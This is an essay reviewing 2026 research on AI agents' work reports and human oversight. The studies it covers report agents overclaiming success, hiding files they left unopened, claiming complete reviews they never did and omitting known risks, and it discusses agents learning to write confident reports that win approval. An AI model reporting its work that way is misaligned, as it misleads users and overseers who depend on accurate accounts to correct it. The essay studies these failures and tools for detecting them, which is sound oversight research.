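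The researchers were right not to draw a conclusion from the model's estimate that 35% of claims lacked support. A product that relied on such a lenient judge could attach a link that makes a false claim look supported.

A more reliable estimate comes from the same collection of sessions. For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), one researcher compared 435 reports with the preceding records and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%).

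They also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. The proportions may differ for errors that users didn't notice.

Many of the overstatements accompanied real work. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had uploaded them to the wrong place. Another reported that the new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", although the health check was for an older version. A third tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it should start normally, but it froze the next time the user tried it.

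A user who opened the log in these cases would find real tests and a real health check. These are evidence of what the agent did, but they don't establish the result it reported. The same is true of the click that failed to add an item to the pizza order.

Inaccurate reporting may also become more prominent as agents improve in other ways. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 coding sessions for problems that users had objected to. The overall rate of problems fell over time, but inaccurate reports by the agent made up a growing share of them, though such reports did not necessarily become more frequent.

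### Omissions that matter

Counting omitted actions doesn't distinguish a routine file search from an unresolved risk. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested what reports left out by using 4,799 questions about facts in the full records of 37 coding tasks, such as failed attempts and remaining risks. A language model answered 52% of the questions correctly from the agent's reports and 93% from the full record.

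In one run, the agent discovered that a password change could cause a server error for someone using a second device, but it never mentioned this in its reports. The gap was also large (35 percentage points) at the end of the 30 runs that fixed the bug, so a user with a working fix may still not know about the remaining risks.

Some questions covered details a supervisor wouldn't need, but the gap was still 36 points among the questions that two other language models picked out as relevant. No people helped make that selection or answered the questions, so the study measures how much information the reports contained, not how well users would judge the work.

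Agents more often mentioned a fact without enough detail than left it out completely. One human annotator put such cases at 55% of the missing information, and another put them at 59%. In one example, an agent mentioned a fake database test but didn't explain that it had written two scripts with different purposes. Adding evidence from the record helped, but adding a brief mention of a missing fact made no detectable difference.

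Length is only part of the problem. When Xu and colleagues had reports rewritten from the full record without making them longer, the share of correct answers rose by about eight percentage points. The agents could answer 94% of the questions when asked directly, but a user who has never heard of the password problem won't know to ask about it.

Omissions are especially bad in reviews, because people rely on reviews to find problems. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five review tasks, three involving code and two involving documents, and planted defects in the files. The evidence therefore applies a little beyond programming. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw at least one line that appeared in no other file.

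| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of the 1,140 runs, and in 80% of the runs with unopened files they hid this or claimed a complete review. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce this behaviour, so the rates are probably lower in everyday work.

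Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed the most defects, partly because many of them were reviewing mathematical proofs, where the defects were hard to find. But the admission gave their users a reason to look further. Agents that claimed a complete review missed fewer defects, but their users had no warning that any had been missed. This is one reason to judge a report's accuracy separately from the quality of the work.

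Admissions of failure may also be more credible than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents had to build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 in which the agent admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but they suggest that users should focus their checking on claims of success.

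### Linking claims to evidence

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose that displays link each claim about an action to the logged action, and each claim about an outcome to the check that established it. The display would also mark planned steps that have no match in the log, and logged actions that have no match in the plan. Applied to the cases above, it might look like this:

| Plan or report | Evidence needed | What the display could show |
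|---|---|---|
| "I updated the settings file" | The edit | A link to the edit |
| "All tests pass" | A test run and its result | No test run found |
| "Deployed and healthy" | A health check of the new version | The check covers an older version |
| Planned check of a website | A visit to the website | No matching action |

The last row would have been useful in the Waypoint study, where agents skipped several of the tests and final checks that users had asked for in ordinary plans. The health check is the difficult case because only linking the claim to a successful check would make the claim look better supported than it is. The display also has to show which version the check covered.

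Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) built a working version of such links in *LEDGER*. Their software copies the session record unchanged and splits it into individual messages, commands and results. A language model then groups these into steps and phases, and connects them with labelled links. A "supports" link runs from a piece of evidence to a claim, and a "checked_by" link runs from a change to the test that checked it. A reviewer can follow the links from the final claim back to the original record.

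In one demonstration, an agent added a route-finding function to a software library. Its first test run covered the main behaviour. It then looked at how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard, and tested the safeguard separately. At the end, the agent reported one passing run, but the linked record showed which test covered which behaviour, so a reviewer could see which behaviour was untested.

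The copied record is reliable, but the language model can group steps wrongly or draw a false link. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the linked view as an aid to review and keep the original record accessible. Ideally, the display would also show which links a model inferred. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such systems, distinguishes evidence that supports a claim, evidence that contradicts it, and evidence that fails to support it. If a display showed only a green link or no link, users couldn't tell a failed test from a missing one.

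Many links would have no check to point to. In the sessions analysed in *Soei* (2026), which proposes a similar system, agents marked 322 to-do items as completed after editing code. For 58% of these items, they did not check their work between the edit and the mark. When they did check, they mostly ran the program they had changed, and only 4.5% of the checks were formal tests. The display would have to recognise these informal checks, or it would show so many warnings that users might start ignoring them.

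Language models can find unsupported claims much more reliably than the weak judge in the SWE-chat study might suggest. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra and a list of common reporting errors to compare each claim with the record. It caught 87% of the claims that the researchers had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of the claims it flagged were flagged correctly. When the same model was given a one-sentence request instead, it caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct.

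These results depend on the researchers' standard of evidence. In one case, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The log recorded that the file had not existed before and that the command had succeeded. The researchers accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had confirmed that the file existed. A cautious user might prefer the stricter standard, though it would produce more alarms.

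### What tests with users leave open

Neither LEDGER nor FaithDetector provides evidence from users. Kim and colleagues present two demonstrations, and Yang and colleagues say the effect on people's decisions still needs testing.

User studies of related displays don't fill this gap. HANSEL, by Zhang and colleagues, and the linked checklist both led people to evidence, but neither clearly made their judgments more accurate. The tool by Suh and colleagues lets people trace a research finding back to the decision that produced it, but Suh and colleagues didn't score users' judgments.

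None of these studies tested the effect of linking a reported outcome to the check that was supposed to establish it. Researchers could test this by giving people final reports in which some claims are true, some have no check behind them, and some rest on a check that was run on the wrong version. Half of the participants would see the links and half would not. The links should help most when there was no check, because the display can show that it is missing. When the check was run on the wrong version, people might see that it passed and look no further.

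## How much people read, and what they take as proof

A link from "All tests pass" to a test run helps only if the user opens it and can tell what the test proves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that was sometimes wrong and recorded how they checked its work. Nearly everyone checked something, but they fixed only 39% of the errors that the automatic checks missed, and when they failed, they were usually confident that the code was right.

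### Six tasks with a coding agent

All participants knew at least basic Python. In each of six short tasks, the agent wrote one function directly into a file, such as one to add up club members' charges and refunds. Participants could reread the requirements, inspect and edit the code, run it with their own inputs, and question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before participants could move on, but they were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

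Each participant had two tasks of each kind, one in each round of three:

| Kind of task | Agent's code | Automatic checks | How to find the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | Right | Pass | – |
| Silent defect | Wrong | Pass | Read the code closely or run a well-chosen test |
| Obvious defect | Wrong | Fail | Read the comment beside the failed checks |

Dissanayake and colleagues separate three meanings of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully participants think they checked, which they rated after each task. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to get evidence, such as rereading the requirements or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

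Participants readily spotted the obvious defects, which the failed checks had flagged. They fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable outcome. After 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Average confidence was 4.13 across the silent-defect tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues don't give separate averages for the other two kinds of task, but they compare people who fixed a silent defect with people who missed one. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for those who fixed the defect and 4.12 for those who missed it. In the second, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. The programmers' stated confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether the code worked.

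### Why ordinary checks missed the defects

In the task about charges and refunds, the agent's function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. If a member pays $50 and gets $50 back, the total should be zero, but the function returns $50. Rerunning the supplied example doesn't reveal the error. Neither does testing a cancelled charge, which is a sensible test because the requirements include cancellations. To find the error, the user has to test a refund or notice the mistake in the code.

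The researchers traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks:

| Furthest point reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a real requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

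In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. Some had asked the agent to check its own code or to "handle edge cases", which felt like checking but left the agent to decide what might be wrong. A better display of evidence might have helped some of them, though it would have helped less with the five who misread evidence that was on the screen.

*From Review to Reuse* (2026) studied agents that updated spreadsheets and posted messages. Reviewers who looked only at the output caught the error in 1 of 10 cases. Those who also looked at a diagram of the agent's steps caught it in 4 of 8. Those who compared sources, for instance by checking the output against the request or rerunning a step, caught it in 17 of 23. Reviewers chose their own methods, so some of the difference may be because more careful reviewers chose more thorough checks.

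People who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Part of that extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

The eye tracking was less informative. Participants wore smart glasses that recorded where they looked. Overall, those who fixed the defect had fewer fixations per minute than those who didn't, but individual participants had more when they succeeded than when they failed. These results give a product little basis for inferring careful reading from a user's gaze. Heart rate and breathing didn't distinguish successes from failures.

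Programming skill mattered more than experience with agents, which made no detectable difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Participants also fixed more errors in the second round (51%) than in the first (28%), after seeing how their first three solutions performed. They were no more likely to add their own checks (92% in the first round and 91% in the second), but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Practice may explain some of this improvement. Results also depended heavily on the type of error, as participants fixed 75% of the refund errors but only 8% of the errors that merged back-to-back classes. The overall rate of 39% is therefore a poor guide to how often people would miss errors in other work.

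An obvious failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This result is only suggestive, because the 11 cases came from six people.

### What developers read in practice

The interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* help explain why people settle for general checks. The researchers spoke to 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers did most of their checking after the agent had finished, and how much they checked depended on the job. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would need to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

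The developers rarely watched the agent work. The researchers suspect this was because the developers had already divided the work into small pieces, so each run was short and its result fairly easy to review. Watching also had limited use. One developer found that an agent that had gone wrong didn't recover when given better instructions, and so would stop it and start again. Others waited for indirect signs of trouble, such as a run that took unusually long.

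Several developers judged the plan instead of the work, assuming that a good plan meant a good result. This is risky because agents don't always carry out the steps they planned.

People also relied on test results instead of reading the code, because the results are much quicker to read. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the product manager or designer wanted. That is true, but such a guarantee is hard to make. In the experiment with silent defects, many participants relied on the checks despite an explicit warning that the checks were incomplete.

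Some developers also skimmed summaries and function names, or trusted the agent because they didn't know the subject. Reading everything doesn't help much if the reader can't recognise a mistake. One developer said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," about a feature they had released in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier.

Developers also felt they had to review everything again after the agent fixed a problem, because it might have changed other parts of the code. The researchers asked developers about their habits but didn't test how many errors they missed.

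In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers each use a coding agent for one task. The engineers paid the most attention while planning. As the agent worked, two of them looked around the room, and another said, "I'm not reading all of that." Afterwards, none could recall how many functions the program had, and only two could explain what the first function did.

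The study had only four people and no comparison group, so it can only suggest that attention declines. People also don't need to count functions to judge a program that copies columns between spreadsheets. One of the engineers did notice that the output was inconsistent, and kept correcting the agent until the output was right.

### When reading is worth the time

Skipping the history may be a reasonable decision. Reading it pays, on average, when:

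chance of an error × extra chance of catching it by reading × cost of missing it > reading time

Suppose a result has a 10% chance of being wrong, reading the action history raises the chance of catching an error by 50 percentage points, and a missed error takes 120 minutes to fix. Reading then saves an average of 0.10 × 0.50 × 120 = 6 minutes of repair time. If the history takes four minutes to read, the net saving is two minutes. If the agent is wrong only 2% of the time, reading saves an average of 1.2 minutes of repair time but still takes four. In this example, reading breaks even at an error rate of about 6.7%.

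| Situation | Chance of error | Extra chance of catching it | Cost of missing it | Average saving | After four minutes' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reliable agent | 10% | 50 points | 120 minutes | 6 minutes | +2 minutes |
| More reliable agent | 2% | 50 points | 120 minutes | 1.2 minutes | −2.8 minutes |
| Less reliable agent, with false reassurance | 10% | 30 points | 120 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −0.4 minutes |
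| More reliable agent, high stakes | 2% | 50 points | 40 hours | 24 minutes | +20 minutes |

In the row with false reassurance, a user who reads the history and finds nothing wrong skips a later check, such as looking at the aquarium's ticket page before paying. Suppose that out of every 100 errors, reading catches 50 that would otherwise go unnoticed, and the skipped check would have caught 20 of the rest. The net benefit of reading then falls from 50 points to 30, and the history is no longer worth four minutes. If the skipped check would have caught more errors than reading does, the history makes things worse even if reading it takes no time. The rise in confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found among people who accepted wrong answers therefore matters, even though their checklist did not change the number of errors caught.

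The extra chance of catching an error is the hardest number to estimate. It depends partly on whether the history contains any sign of the error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. An attentive human reader could in principle have done better. In the other 28%, the reader would have had to know or suspect something that wasn't in the record.

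Wang and colleagues also found that errors usually occurred early. In the median run, the first error came 18% of the way through, long before any symptom appeared. A user who reads only the last few steps will often see the agent working sensibly from an earlier mistake.

The calculation also leaves out correct results that readers reject. If reading makes a user reject 3% of the correct results, and each rejection wastes 20 minutes, the average time saved falls by roughly another half a minute. With a very reliable agent, these false alarms can waste more time than the agent's errors.

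Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, set out a more complete version for people who use AI at work. In words, their formula is:

value of checking = chance that the AI is wrong × chance of detecting the error × (value at stake × chance that redoing the work succeeds − cost of redoing it) − cost of checking

The part in brackets is a useful correction, because finding an error helps someone less if they can't fix it. Four of the participants who recognised a silent defect could not fix it.

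Their model also shows how a sensible employee can check too little. Suppose a missed error creates 120 minutes of work for a company, but colleagues do most of the repair and the employee who missed it spends only 30 minutes on it. With a 10% error rate, four minutes of reading saves the company six minutes on average and the employee one and a half. The employee will skip the history, even if they are not lazy or too trusting, and the company will be worse off. A clearer display helps only if it cuts the reading time enough to make checking worthwhile for the employee. The company could also give the employee time for checking, or a reason to care about the time colleagues would lose.

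People do seem to weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos (2022) reports that overreliance fell when explanations were easier to understand and when participants could earn more for a correct answer, and concludes that overreliance is partly "a strategic choice". That fits the interviews, in which developers checked code for larger systems more closely than code for prototypes.

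For high-stakes tasks, the harm from a missed error can outweigh everything else in the formula. At a 2% error rate, a mistake that would take 40 hours to repair justifies up to 24 minutes of reading. Averages are also a poor guide when someone couldn't recover from the worst case. Minutes saved on other errands can't make up for a family's savings lost in a mistaken transfer, so the family may want to check even when checking isn't worth the time on average. It has to check before the transfer, since reading an accurate history afterwards won't bring the money back.

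But when a mistake would have serious consequences, users have reason to check the agent's work, and they can do that without reading its history. Opening the official ticket page might take a minute and catch most errors in the aquarium's prices. If so, it is a better use of time than spending four minutes on a step list, whatever the error rate.

### Making people act before they accept

Some designers try to get people to check an AI's answers more carefully by making those answers harder to accept. A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick decision and makes people think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before they see the AI's. The idea came from medicine, where doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to avoid hasty diagnoses.

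*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary and "forcing" designs for showing AI advice in a study of 199 people, well before today's agents. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave advice, which was wrong for a quarter of the meals. The ordinary designs showed the advice and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made participants click to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first.

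| When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong advice | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 points, but people still did much better with no advice than with bad advice. Across all the meals, they chose the right ingredient about as often with the forcing designs (57%) as with the ordinary ones (56%). This suggests that the forcing designs also led people to follow good advice slightly less often, which would be worthwhile only where following wrong advice does more harm than ignoring good advice.

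Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and on average liked and trusted them a little less, though the differences in liking and trust were not statistically significant. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy mental effort.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations. In another study it describes, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw all of it. Withholding information can evidently also remove what people need to find the error.

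Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to a plan preview in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and the resulting draft. Three of the plans had a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving feedback, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed. A third did both, and a control group just clicked a button to proceed.

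People who considered the assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who answered the what-if question missed the most. The difference between those two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The assumptions question did make people more likely to change their first rating of the work, which suggests that they thought about it further but not that they found the mistake.

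In a second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, people who considered the assumptions had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group (odds ratio 0.45). This analysis also reverses which tasks people found easier, so the researchers may have coded the outcome the wrong way round. If they did, the assumptions question worked rather well. As published, the two analyses conflict, and the study only weakly supports adding such questions to plans.

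Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 other people who tried both questions and the plain button. Six preferred the assumptions question, four the what-if question and one the button. People therefore don't always dislike friction, though one participant said the what-if question "interrupted my thought process", and all 12 were in a paid study with no work of their own to finish.

For coding agents, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding friction where people are likely to accept too much, rather than everywhere. A reviewer might have to name the failure they expect before seeing the test results, or give evidence before accepting a risky change. The experiment with silent defects gives some reason to think that naming an expected failure could help, because most participants who missed the refund error and others like it never asked what specifically might go wrong.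 But the reviewer would still have to think of refunds to catch that error. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest having the software point out requirements that no test covers, which would give reviewers a more specific place to start, but they haven't tested this.

### Whether using agents makes people worse at checking them

In the calculation above, a person's ability to catch errors is fixed. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using agents weakens this ability. Checking an agent takes attention, scepticism and knowledge of the work. People who delegate the work get less practice at it, and people who approve one request after another stop thinking about them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar argument about automated factories in 1983, that the better a machine is, the less prepared its operator is for the rare times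 it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry about training agents on users' approvals. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, a tired user's approval rewards whatever the agent did to get it. Agents might then learn to write confident reports that are easy to skim, which would make later users' checking worse. This is plausible, but they don't show that it has happened.

There is still little evidence that people lose skill by using agents. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people who used a coding agent understood the resulting code less well, and that those who accepted its changes automatically understood less than those who reviewed each file. This doesn't show that they lost the ability to understand programs in general, and people who accept changes automatically may differ from careful reviewers in other ways. In the silent-defect experiment, people who often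 delegated long tasks to AI were neither better nor worse than others at finding defects.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it works. The silent-defect experiment gives the objection some support, since participants fixed nearly twice as many defects after a single round of feedback. But in everyday life nobody tells users about the silent defects they missed, so they may never get the feedback they need to adapt.

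The researchers who interviewed the 17 developers view shortcuts more favourably, calling them "necessary adaptations" to systems that produce more than anyone can read. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise warns that constant approval requests can produce only superficial consent. The interview study's position differs less than it seems from the warning about lost skills, which describes shortcuts as practical and recommends fewer, better-chosen interruptions. Passi helped write both.

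They differ in how far users can be trusted to choose what to check. One participant in the silent-defect experiment had put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes, which was reasonable for an exercise. In preliminary interviews for the same project, another person said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." It makes sense for users to decide what to check by how serious a mistake would be, which they often know. Relying on how sure they feel is much less safe, given how confident participants were in broken code.

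Mitchell and colleagues propose that employers schedule breaks, have people regularly do the work without AI, and plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Reviewers could then be told which planted errors they missed, whereas they get no such feedback when a real defect goes unnoticed. Repeating the test with the same people over months could also show whether their ability to catch errors really declines, which a one-hour experiment can't. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge their staff. Reviewers who feared that might start looking for the planted errors instead of the real ones.
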